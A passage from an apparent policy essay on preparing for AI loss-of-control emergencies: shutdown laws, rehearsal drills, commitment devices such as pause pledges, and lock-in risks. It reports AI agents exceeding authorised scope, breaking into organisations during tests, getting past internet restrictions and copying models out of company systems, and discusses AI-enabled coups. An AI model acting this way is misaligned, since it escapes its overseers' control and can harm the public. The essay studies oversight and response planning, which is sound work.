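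Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal standard and then stop competing to be safer. This is a fair criticism of a rule that only requires companies to have a shutdown mechanism. It applies less to California's plan, under which evaluators would keep looking for ways the mechanism could fail.

*Reason* also reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to one incident. The text is dated 13 July, before either company had made the attack public, so the sponsors can't have written it in response to that news. They were evidently worried already, though the timing doesn't make the bill well designed.

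The risk of misuse is harder to dismiss. Congress abandoned a 2010 proposal for emergency powers over the internet, partly because people feared that a government could use them to suppress speech. AI models are also a means of communication, and an administration could use the broad definition of lost control against a company it disliked. The Kill Switch Act gives officials no access to the company's servers, requires any order to be proportionate, and provides for a report to Congress. But most of these checks come after the order, when the company may already have lost its customers.

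The government would still have power over AI developers if the bill were rejected. In June, the Commerce Department disabled two models through an unpublished letter, under a law that excludes most court review. A statute with listed triggers and a right of appeal would be an improvement on that, and a larger one if it also barred officials from using export controls instead, which neither proposal does.

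Copies of a model outside the developer's control are a problem for every proposal. According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that a model already running on independent servers is hard to disable. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so an order to the developer would leave every downloaded copy running. Someone who has stolen a model's weights won't obey an order to shut it down. Officials could ask cloud companies to cut off the computers running the copies, but would first have to find those computers. The power to shut down the developer's own systems is therefore most useful before any copy leaves them.

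As Thierer says, American law doesn't govern Chinese systems, and strict rules could put American companies at a disadvantage. California's jurisdiction is even narrower, but several of the leading developers are based there, and its laws can apply, within limits, to companies elsewhere that do business in the state. Wiblin argues that the companies couldn't move all their researchers out of California within a few months. He expects them to go to court instead, claiming that the state is violating free speech, regulating beyond its borders or denying them due process.

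An order that stops only American companies gains at most as much time as their lead over the next competitor. Shutting down a runaway system in an American data centre, though, doesn't require China to do anything. But if the danger is that every leading developer is close to building such a system, the United States would need China to stop its own companies too. American officials can ask through the new channel, but the request would be more convincing if they could show that they had the legal power to stop American companies.

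## Rehearsing the decision

An official with the legal power to shut down an AI model can still lose hours finding out whom to call and what else would shut down with it. Rehearsal is meant to save some of that time. The best evidence on whether it does comes from medicine and aviation, where emergencies are common enough to study.

### Checklists in surgery

Cardiac arrests and massive bleeding are common in large hospitals, but any one doctor may rarely face them. In a trial published in 2013, Arriaga and colleagues asked 17 surgical teams from three Boston-area hospitals to manage 106 simulated emergencies. Each team had checklists available for a randomly assigned half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the rest. The teams included anaesthesia staff, nurses and technologists, with a participant playing the surgeon (Medical Xpress, 2013).

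The teams missed 23% of the life-saving steps when working from memory and 6% when using checklists. Every team did better with checklists. After adjusting for the hospital, the scenario, learning and tiredness, the researchers estimated that checklists cut the risk of missing a step by 72%, with a likely range of 58% to 82%. Other simulations had similar results. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites one on a surgical ward, where a written aid reduced missed steps from 33% to 10%.

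This is strong evidence for writing the response down, but weaker evidence for rehearsing it. Arriaga and colleagues compared teams with and without a checklist, not teams with and without rehearsal, and their main result was the number of missed steps, not time taken or deaths. Doctors know from long experience which steps save a patient whose heart has stopped. Nobody has that experience with a runaway AI system, so a checklist for one could lead people to reliably carry out the wrong steps.

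### Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese about two minutes after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust at 2,818 feet. The pilots landed on the Hudson River three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived. The times below come from the NTSB's accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010).

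| Seconds after the bird strike | What the pilots did |
|---|---|
| 10 | Captain starts the auxiliary power unit, a backup source of electricity |
| 12 | Captain takes over the controls |
| 17 | Captain calls for the checklist for losing both engines |
| 39 | First officer begins the checklist |
| About 60 | Captain tells air traffic control they may end up in the Hudson |
| 137 | Captain tells air traffic control they will be in the Hudson |
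| 153 | First officer reports that the engines won't restart; captain asks for the flaps |
| 212 | Recording ends |

Airbus had designed the checklist for failures above 20,000 feet, where its aircraft spend most of their time. It was three pages long, and the pilots got through about a third of it. One step called for a speed of 300 knots to restart the engines, but the plane never exceeded 214 after the strike. The advice on landing in water came near the end, so the pilots never reached it. Airbus had moved that advice into the engine checklist in 2005, after crews complained that it was hard to switch between procedures. The change solved that problem but made the checklist longer.

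The captain's most useful early action was starting the auxiliary power unit, which kept the plane's electronic protection against stalling. The checklist put this step later, and the pilots never got that far in it.

Practice saved the first officer time. He had qualified on the A320 only two weeks earlier, and he said that because of this training he knew at once which checklist he needed. He had it out by the time the captain asked. But he then spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that were too badly damaged to run. The airline's simulator sessions started this emergency at 25,000 feet and always ended with an engine restarting, so pilots never practised what to do if neither engine restarted. A summary of the investigation's conclusions, FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings* (2025), adds that the pilots wouldn't have spent this time if the engines' control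 system could have shown them that the engines were beyond repair.

Investigators later had pilots try to reach an airport in a simulator. When the pilots turned back immediately, they landed safely in 8 of 15 attempts. The investigators also ran one attempt with a 35-second delay, to allow for the time real pilots need to understand the problem and decide what to do, and it failed. One attempt is weak evidence, but it was probably too late to reach a runway by the time anyone could have decided to try. There was more time to land on the river, but still not enough to complete the prepared procedure.

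NTSB (2010) recommended that pilots train for engine failures at low altitude. It also called for guidelines on emergency checklists that consider the order of critical steps, the time needed, the mental workload, and ways out for crews who are in the wrong procedure. An AI company could likewise write at the top of each plan how much time it needs. A plan that starts by convening a committee within two hours is useless against an agent that can copy itself out of the company's systems in 20 minutes, so the company would need a second plan, perhaps five lines long, for the engineer on duty.

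### The Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. They are part of a series called Day After AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is often defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In each two-hour exercise, 10 to 16 players act as the president's most senior national security advisers. Players need no preparation, which makes it easier to recruit busy officials and to run the same scenario again.

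In the first turn, a cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss what the president should do. The second turn is set a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls, which are spreading around the world and taking over factories for unknown reasons.

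The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI system, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation in the same week, so a wrong guess in the first turn would have been hard to undo in the second.

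Players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. These measures are good candidates for deciding in advance, because officials could start on them before investigators found the culprit.

The players thought the government couldn't analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, partly because most of the experts work for private companies. They didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first, or whether anyone could shut down only the affected machines. They wanted backups for essential services, a way to communicate that the agents couldn't have compromised, and a detailed plan, written before the crisis, for finding and shutting down compromised systems. In two of the exercises, players argued about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians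 might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would destroy machines the country needed to recover.

The Hugging Face breach has since borne out the players' worry about attribution, because OpenAI's staff did not connect it with their own agents until four days after it became public. But the design of the exercise limits what anyone can conclude from the players' requests. RAND's scenario left the culprit unknown in the first turn, which made it likely that players would ask for better ways to find one. Players could also ask for any capability without having to pay for it or give up another.

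The mix of players also matters. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of the 12 in the third exercise were analysts. There was no comparison group with a prepared plan, and the published results don't include how long decisions took. The exercises therefore help identify questions that a plan has to answer, but they can't show that a plan would work. Smith and colleagues propose a better test for future runs, giving players a ready-made playbook to criticise or the ability to trace the attack quickly.

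### Finding a weakness and fixing it

In August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a four-day exercise called Crimson Contagion, about a new strain of bird flu that spreads quickly between people. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and the White House National Security Council.

HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes serious weaknesses that the exercise revealed. HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no way to assign tasks to other departments. It would need more than $10 billion in new money immediately and didn't have it. The country couldn't make enough masks, needles, vaccines or drugs, and would be competing with other countries for imports. HHS and the federal disaster agency used different information systems, so they struggled to keep a shared picture of events.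 States were confused about how to ask for supplies.

HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) is dated October, more than two months before WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan. The United States then faced many of the problems found in the exercise during the real pandemic. Stars and Stripes (2021) quotes GAO, Congress's audit office, as saying that "challenges identified in prior exercises and incidents persisted during the COVID-19 response."

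Nobody could have built a mask industry in two months, and HHS couldn't appropriate $10 billion for itself or give itself authority over the rest of the government. But many of the problems were much older than the exercise, and Think Global Health traces the failure to prepare back twenty years. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) found that the main federal agencies had held 74 joint exercises on biological threats between 2009 and 2019, but didn't routinely work together to look for problems that kept recurring. At about seven exercises a year, the agencies had plenty of practice, but they lacked a way to make sure that somebody with enough power dealt with the results.

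### A drill for an AI company

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI developers hold regular exercises to check whether their procedures for escalating an incident work. Suppose a company rehearses its response to an agent that is copying a model to outside computers and will finish in 90 minutes (the scenario and its figures are invented). The drill could run as follows.

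The company runs the drill with whoever is on duty that day, since a real incident may happen when its best team is off duty. The manager who would approve a shutdown takes part in person, because a stand-in can only guess what she would decide. A lawyer, the cloud provider's emergency contact and the government official who would receive the report also join. Someone from outside the company runs the drill and keeps the time.

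The rehearsal is timed from when the first sign appears in the logs, not from when someone raises the alarm. Staff have to carry out each step on a test system instead of saying that they would. Silicon Valley Bank, which hadn't tested its access to emergency loans in the year before it collapsed, is a warning against assuming that an untried arrangement will work.

| Part of the decision | Minutes in the plan | Minutes in the drill |
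|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 | 35 |
| Verification | 15 | 20 |
| Deliberation | 10 | 15 |
| Authorisation | 5 | 40 |
| Execution | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 45 | 120 |

The company believed it could respond in half the window, but in the drill it responded 30 minutes too late. More practice at deliberating could save at most 15 minutes. Reaching the manager took 40 minutes, so letting the duty engineer act alone after five minutes would cut the total response time to 85 minutes. That would leave only five minutes to spare, so the company should work on detection next.

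The organiser changes one thing about the rehearsal without telling the players. The manager might be on a plane, the company's chat system might be compromised, or the alarm might be false. At least once a year, the written plan should be wrong for the event. For example, the agent that seems to be stealing the model could be moving it away from a real thief. Pilots who had practised only successful restarts had no chance to learn when to give up on one, and a company that rehearses only successful shutdowns would have no chance to learn when to give up on a shutdown.

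Drills and tests can cause false alarms, as they did in Hawaii and at NORAD, so the company should mark every drill message clearly and keep the test system separate from the live one. It should also store the results where its own AI models can't read them, since a hostile system could learn from them exactly where the company is slow and by how much.

After the exercise, the organiser questions every player separately before the group discussion, because people often keep quiet about what they didn't understand. During the Crimson Contagion exercise, three of the 12 states reported that they were unclear about how the government would distribute vaccine and emergency supplies, but nearly all 12 said so at the meeting afterwards. Each weakness then goes to a named person with the money and authority to fix it, along with a deadline. If only a regulator or legislature can fix it, the company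 sends them the finding in writing and asks for a reply. The company closes each item only when staff have repeated the part of the exercise that failed and met the target.

A company with several shifts could also test its plan by copying the surgical trial. If six teams each handled four short scenarios, two with the written plan and two without, the company could compare 24 results on time taken and steps missed. It would need to repeat the drills, because staff change jobs and crisis skills fade, a problem that *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence* notes among surgical teams.

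Before the drill, the company should decide what happens if it misses a repair deadline. For example, if it still can't cut an agent's connection within 90 minutes, it could keep its most capable agents off the internet until it can. That would protect the model and give the people who want those agents back online a reason to finish the repair.

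## Making the commitment hold in the crisis

A company may promise to keep its most capable agents off the internet until it has repaired a weakness. If the repair runs late while customers are waiting and a competitor has just launched a similar product, the promise becomes harder to keep, and the people who made it can usually change it.

### Why a good promise is hard to keep

A rule that is best to announce may not be best to follow when the moment comes, a problem economists call time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where a government wants nobody to build houses. If people were sure the government would never build dams and levees there, they would live elsewhere. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the better policy. People know this in advance, so they build there anyway, and the government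 then builds the dams and levees.

The officials aren't foolish or short-sighted. At each point they choose the best action, taking all its later effects into account. They leave out the effect that people's expectations of this choice had on earlier decisions. If *S* is the benefit to society, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are people's earlier and later decisions, and *π*₂ is the later policy, the missing term is

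(∂*x*₁/∂*π*₂) × [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)]

The first factor measures how much people's earlier decisions depend on the policy they expect. The second measures how much those decisions matter to society. If either is zero, the best plan is simply to choose the best action on the day. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem can arise even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't require conflicting interests.

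### A promise to pause

Suppose a developer considers promising to stop work for three months if its model fails a safety test (all the figures are invented). If people believe the promise, it is worth 20 units to the developer, because regulators trust the developer and good researchers want to work there. The model has a 25% chance of failing, and the developer's response to a failure depends on how close its nearest rival is.

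| After a failed test | Pause | Carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Rival a year behind | −10 | −30 |
| Rival a month behind | −60 | −30 |

Carrying on costs 30 because there might be an accident. If the rival is a year behind, the company will pause whether or not it has promised to. If the company knows that the rival will be only a month behind, it can expect the following before the test:

- if people believe the promise and the company keeps it: 20 − 0.25 × 60 = 5
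- if it makes no promise, or nobody believes it: −0.25 × 30 = −7.5

The company does better if it makes the promise and keeps it. But by the time the model fails, the company already has the 20, and it would lose 60 by pausing and only 30 by carrying on, so it carries on. Regulators and researchers who can work this out won't believe the promise, so the company never gets the 20, and its expected payoff is −7.5 instead of 5.

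The company would keep its promise to pause if breaking it carried a penalty of more than 30. It would also keep it if a joint pause cost the company only 10 and the rival were more than 60% likely to join in. A one-month pause that cost 20 would be worth carrying out too, if a month were long enough to fix the model.

The table includes only the company's own losses. An accident might harm the public far more than the company, so the public could want a pause even if the company would be better off never promising one. Making the promise more believable doesn't resolve that conflict, but a law might.

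### Automatic budget cuts in the United States

Congress tried to bind itself in August 2011. It told a committee of senators and representatives from both parties to find at least $1.5 trillion in savings over ten years. If the committee failed, automatic cuts, split equally between defence and other programmes, would save $1.2 trillion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act of 2011* (2015), lower interest payments were to provide 18% of that $1.2 trillion, which left about $109 billion in cuts each year for nine years.

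The committee announced on 21 November 2011 that it couldn't agree. Congress then postponed the first cuts from January to March 2013 and made them $24 billion smaller, but let the rest go ahead. The cuts reduced most annual defence spending by 7.8% and most other annual spending by 5%. Later in 2013, Congress restored about half of the next year's cut to annual budgets and a fifth of the following year's. Lynch, a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, describes how Congress kept raising the spending limits for later years. The limits expired in 2021.

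The cuts to programmes that don't need a new budget each year, such as Medicare, lasted longer. Congress extended them several times, and by 2019 they were due to run until 2029. One likely reason is that these cuts continued unless Congress acted, whereas having to pass annual budgets gave it a regular chance to relax the limits on other spending.

The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 created another trigger. The White House budget office keeps a running total of how much new laws on taxes and benefits add to the deficit. If the total shows a debt at the end of a congressional session, the president has 14 days to order cuts large enough to cover it. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) found that no president had ever had to order these cuts. Between 2010 and 2025, Congress left all or part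 of the cost of 82 measures, including both tax cuts and spending, out of the total, and five other laws erased balances that had built up. Together they removed about $17 trillion from the running ten-year total.

In November 2025, Congress wiped the balance again in the law that reopened the government after a shutdown. Without that, the required cuts would have been about $529 billion in one year. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation* notes that Social Security and Medicaid are exempt and that Medicare can lose only 4%. The rest would have had to come from other programmes, but the Congressional Budget Office (2025) calculated that the required cuts would be significantly larger than all the money available in them, so they could not have been made in full.

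House Budget Committee Democrats called the cuts a "pointless sequestration exercise" that endangered vital programmes. Maya MacGuineas, president of the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, replied in the group's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO* that lawmakers who disliked the cuts had plenty of ways to replace them. Both have a point, because the penalty was impossible to carry out in full, but Congress also waived it without making any other savings instead.

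The two triggers differ in who could cancel them. In 2011 the parties' failure to agree set off the cuts, and the same disagreement made the cuts hard to cancel. Under pay-as-you-go, a majority that wants to pass an expensive law sets off the penalty, but it can waive the penalty in the same law. An AI company's promise resembles pay-as-you-go if the executives who want to release a model can also change the rule that forbids it.

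### Credit Suisse

After the financial crisis of 2008, governments wrote rules for closing or restructuring giant banks without another hurried rescue. Each bank needed a resolution plan for doing this while keeping essential services running. Under Credit Suisse's plan, the authorities could turn certain bonds into shares so that investors would bear the losses (a "bail-in"). The bank received full marks for its planning only months before it collapsed, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023).

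In summer 2022 the Swiss regulator, FINMA, asked Credit Suisse to prepare to sell parts of its business, and later the whole bank, while FINMA prepared a plan to restructure it. Customers had been losing confidence in Credit Suisse for years, and the American bank failures of March 2023 made this worse. The authorities could restructure Credit Suisse as planned, take it into public ownership or merge it with its larger rival, UBS. On 19 March, the two banks announced a merger. FINMA (2023) explained that the authorities considered this the fastest way to stabilise the situation and less risky than restructuring.

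The Expert Group on Banking Stability's *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023), a report for the Swiss finance ministry, compares the three options. All of them needed emergency law and large central bank loans, partly backed by the government. The plan would have kept Credit Suisse running as a bank and let the authorities sell parts of it later, including to foreign buyers. But no bank of global importance had ever gone through a resolution, and the bail-in was risky. The merger was simpler and quickly restored confidence.

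The merger had drawbacks too. The government guaranteed UBS against up to 9 billion francs of losses on Credit Suisse's assets. UBS gave up that guarantee within five months, and the government earned about 200 million francs from its guarantees. But UBS is now the only Swiss bank of global importance, so the authorities can't merge it with another one if it fails.

It is unclear whether the authorities broke a commitment or found a better option. The Financial Stability Board (2023), an international body that sets standards for resolution, concluded that the rules had given them an "executable alternative" to the merger. FINMA's chief executive, Urban Angehrn, said similarly that the plans gave the authorities options that hadn't existed ten years earlier (FINMA's statement of April 2023). Both organisations had reason to defend rules that they had helped to write or apply. The expert group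 is more doubtful and leaves open whether the plan could have worked at all.

Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* lists bank regulation as an example of time inconsistency, and Credit Suisse's failure shows why. The authorities wiped out about 16 billion francs of one kind of bond, which they would have done under any of the options. But they did not carry out the bail-in, and shareholders kept some of their investment. Investors in the next failing bank may hope for the same and take more risks, like people who build on a flood plain. Switzerland can discourage them only by making UBS's plan more believable than Credit Suisse's was.

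### Anthropic's pledge

According to GovAI, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, included a promise to stop development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise didn't depend on what competitors did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which would have required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

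Anthropic kept to the less demanding part of its policy. It put the stricter safeguards of May 2025 in place alone and at a reasonable cost. But in February 2026, before it reached the policy's higher levels, it dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

Anthropic says it made the change partly because ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade anyone else to act and the political climate had turned against regulation. It also doubted that one company could provide the strongest safeguards, citing a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

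Competition was part of the reason. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* cites a company statement that mentions "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This situation matches the second row of the developer's table, where the rival is a month behind.

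In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that all AI companies' safety promises are worthless. He asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. The revised policy may also have made competitors less likely to pause, since they can no longer count on Anthropic to do the same.

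In Anthropic's defence, it considered keeping the pledge in name by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them, but rejected this because it would undermine the intended spirit of the policy. Withdrawing a promise openly is also better than letting governments rely on it until it fails. But Anthropic gave up the promise because of a race it expected, and a promise to pause is most useful in that kind of race.

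The new policy contains two conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies in a close race if even one competitor lacks strong safeguards. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

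### The pauses of 2026

Six months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic stopped some of its work anyway. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

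OpenAI stopped work several times. The table shows whether a rule written beforehand caused each stop. These are judgements based on what the companies and news agencies made public.

| Stop | What came before it | Did a prior trigger produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses internal work on GPT-6 Astra that doesn't meet stronger controls, early August | It can't rule out critical cyber capabilities | Partly, because its framework already defined that level |
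| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face breach | Apparently improvised |
| Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations and pauses riskier training, August | The break-ins during its tests | Apparently improvised |
| OpenAI pauses other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, late September | An agent gets past internet restrictions | Apparently improvised |
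| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests find that the model doesn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | Partly, because the tests were planned but the response seems to have been a judgement |

Reuters reported the first and last of these stops, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gives the date of the August restart. News agencies differ on the cause of the September pause. The Press Trust of India links it to an agent that got past the restrictions on 20 September, and the Associated Press to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

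Even the stop that came closest to following a trigger set in advance didn't prevent a release. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the critical level for cyber capabilities. Two days later, it began offering the model to selected customers, with the strongest cyber abilities restricted.

The stops show that companies can pause without having promised to, at least for a few weeks after a public embarrassment. But a takeoff could become dangerous before anything embarrassing happens. Improvised stops also tend to lack agreed conditions for restarting. OpenAI planned to resume the work it stopped in September once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which left the decision to the company's own judgment. If governments or companies adopted the shared thresholds that OpenAI recommended in November, the next stop could have a written trigger and a clearer test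 for restarting.

### What makes a commitment hold

These cases are too few and too different to prove a rule, but some features seem to matter more than others.

| Commitment | Who could cancel it | Cost of keeping it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US budget cuts of 2011 | Congress, if both parties agreed | 5% to 8% of most annual spending in the first year | Carried out late, then relaxed |
| US pay-as-you-go cuts | Congress, in the same law that broke the rule | More than the affected programmes had | Never carried out |
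| Credit Suisse's resolution plan | The Swiss authorities | An untested and risky bail-in | Set aside for a merger |
| Anthropic's stricter safeguards of 2025 | Anthropic | Reasonable, according to the company | Carried out |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Anthropic | Possibly its place in the race | Dropped |

The two commitments that people carried out were the less demanding ones. This is another reason to make the first pause short, since the company may be more likely to cancel a year-long one.

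A default that takes effect without a vote is useful only if cancelling it requires the agreement of someone who wants to keep it. The automatic US budget cuts enacted in 2011 and the snapback of sanctions on Iran both met this condition. An AI developer could set up a similar default in a contract with its cloud provider, so that a large training run stops at the end of each month unless an outside evaluator approves another month. The chief executive could still end the contract, but would have to do so openly and find computing power elsewhere.

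Outside enforcement changes the payoffs directly. In the developer's example, a penalty has to exceed 30 to deter the company if punishment is certain, or 60 if the company thinks it has an even chance of escaping. Courts can enforce a law or contract, but a voluntary policy usually relies on the company's conscience and reputation.

Reciprocal conditions make a promise easier to keep, because a company doesn't fall behind a rival that has also stopped. They work only if each company can check whether the other has stopped. Anthropic's conditional promises take effect only if it has strong or clear evidence about its competitors, which it may never get without inspections. Inspectors at every leading company could provide that evidence.

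Publicity alone may not make a commitment hold. Congress has openly waived the pay-as-you-go cuts for years, and Anthropic announced its own retreat. Publicity works better when outsiders can easily tell that someone has broken the rule, which is one reason Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules. "No training run above this size without an outside signature" is easier to check than a promise to act once a model can do the work of a research team.

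Kydland and Prescott also suggest making rules slow to change, for instance with a two-year delay before new ones take effect. Anthropic's board must consult a separate trust before approving changes to the company's policy, but the company may publish a change on the day it takes effect. A six-month wait before any loosening took effect would give outsiders time to object. Kydland and Prescott would allow faster changes in emergencies. That exception is sensible for most economic policy, but it would make a rule for an AI emergency easiest to change when the rule is supposed to apply.

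### When to abandon the plan

Breaking a commitment is sometimes right. China's regulator was probably right to suspend its market circuit breaker after four days, because the breaker seemed to be making the falls worse. A company shouldn't shut down AI systems that are protecting it from thieves, even if it has promised to.

Suppose a prepared response suits 80% of the emergencies that trigger it (these figures are also invented). When it suits the event, carrying it out is worth 100 and abandoning it is worth nothing. When it doesn't, carrying it out is worth −150, while switching to something better is worth 50. A rule that nobody can break has an expected value of

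0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−150) = 50

Now let an official abandon the plan. She always does so when it doesn't suit the event, but pressure also makes her abandon a suitable plan with probability *a*. The expected value becomes

0.8 × 100 × (1 − *a*) + 0.2 × 50 = 90 − 80*a*

Discretion is better as long as *a* is below 50%. An official who gives in to pressure a quarter of the time achieves 70, compared with 50 under the rigid rule. But if the plan suited 95% of emergencies, the rigid rule would be worth 87.5 and discretion 97.5 − 95*a*, so discretion would be better only if she wrongly abandoned the plan less than about one time in ten.

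To keep *a* low, the plan should separate reasons its drafters foresaw from new facts about the event. A close rival, lost sales and angry customers are foreseeable, so the drafters should have accounted for them when they wrote the rule. Evidence that a shutdown would help a thief is a new fact if the plan assumed there was no thief.

The Swiss authorities also replaced their plan with another response that dealt with the same danger the same weekend. A developer could make such a replacement a condition of canceling a pause. Anyone who wants to cancel would have to name the new fact, propose another measure that contains the danger at least as quickly, and get the signature of someone outside the company. The pause would continue until that person signed.

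## Keeping prepared measures from becoming permanent

A pause that lasts until an outsider signs off on ending it is hard to cancel for good reasons as well as bad ones. If the outsider is overcautious, or nobody can prove that the danger has passed, a pause meant to last two weeks could last for years.

A prepared measure that becomes permanent is a form of lock-in, which can happen in at least three ways. A legislature may write an early and mistaken understanding of a technology into law. Officials may keep an emergency power after the emergency has ended. Or people in a hurry may do something that nobody can undo. An expiry date can remove the law or the emergency power, but it can't restore what a crisis decision has destroyed.

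### A law for digital tape

Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as a law that soon became obsolete. It is a mild example of a mistake that stayed in law. Record companies worried about digital tape recorders, which could make perfect copies. Congress required manufacturers to build in a system that blocked copies of copies and to pay royalties on recorders and blank tapes. The Act's definitions left out ordinary computers. By the end of the decade people were copying music on computers, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act didn't cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player.

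The Act is still in force, but it does little harm because it applies to so little. An outdated AI rule could do more harm. If a law required models to pass a particular test before release, companies could keep complying after their models had learned to cheat on it. Winter and Bullock warn that regulation is more persistent than people expect and may be difficult and costly to change later. One reason may be that companies that have paid to comply with a rule come to like it, especially if it keeps out new competitors.

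### Emergencies that outlast their cause

A US Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated national emergencies still in force, as Little recounts on the History Channel's website. One was the banking emergency President Franklin Roosevelt declared in 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and set rules for new ones. Under the Act, a declaration lapses after a year by default, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*.

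But presidents can renew a declaration every year, usually without anyone's agreement. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists every emergency up to June 2026, including 24 that were more than ten years old and still being renewed. The oldest dates from November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. President Obama ended the main provisions of a 2003 emergency concerning Iraq in 2014 but left the emergency itself in place, and President Trump renewed it in May 2026. Another emergency, declared in August 2001, kept export controls in force after the law authorizing them expired. Congress largely replaced that law in 2018, but the president renewed the emergency again in August 2025.

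Many of these emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions, so presidents may be renewing them as settled foreign policy rather than out of habit. That is a reason to put the sanctions into ordinary law. The yearly expiry date fails as a check because the president both holds the emergency powers and decides whether to renew them.

Congress was supposed to be the other check. The 1976 Act let majorities in both houses end an emergency without the president's signature, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that such votes are unconstitutional. Since then, majorities in both houses haven't been enough to end an emergency that the president wants to keep (Weitzman 2021, *Back to Good*), because overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden signed the resolution.

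Emergencies declared for convenience are harder to defend than old sanctions. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) describes the National Energy Emergency that President Trump declared on his first day back in office. The declaration cited insufficient energy production, yet the government was also obstructing wind power. In January 2026 the president extended it for a year without further explanation. Diamond works for an environmental law centre that opposes the policy, but he identifies a real weakness in the law: declaring an emergency activates nearly 100 legal provisions with no meaningful conditions of their own.

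### Decisions that nobody can undo

A takeoff could make some decisions last much longer than laws do. Today even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who may desert him. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a leader with an automated army and civil service would no longer face that risk. If the AI systems' loyalty never changed, a regime could preserve its values by copying the systems, much as people have preserved constitutions and scriptures. Countries could also bind their automated forces to a treaty that lasted indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret it.

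That treaty would be a perfect precommitment. Nobody could abandon it under pressure, and nobody could correct it either.

A government is most likely to hand over this kind of control in an emergency, when there seems to be no time for anything slower. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could seize power if AI systems loyal to it replaced the people whose cooperation a coup normally requires, and that exclusive access to the most capable systems would make this easier. An expiry date on emergency powers also depends on people. If a president ignores it, officials can refuse to carry out his orders and soldiers can refuse to enforce them. Replacing them with AI systems that always obeyed him would remove that protection, however carefully Congress had drafted the law.

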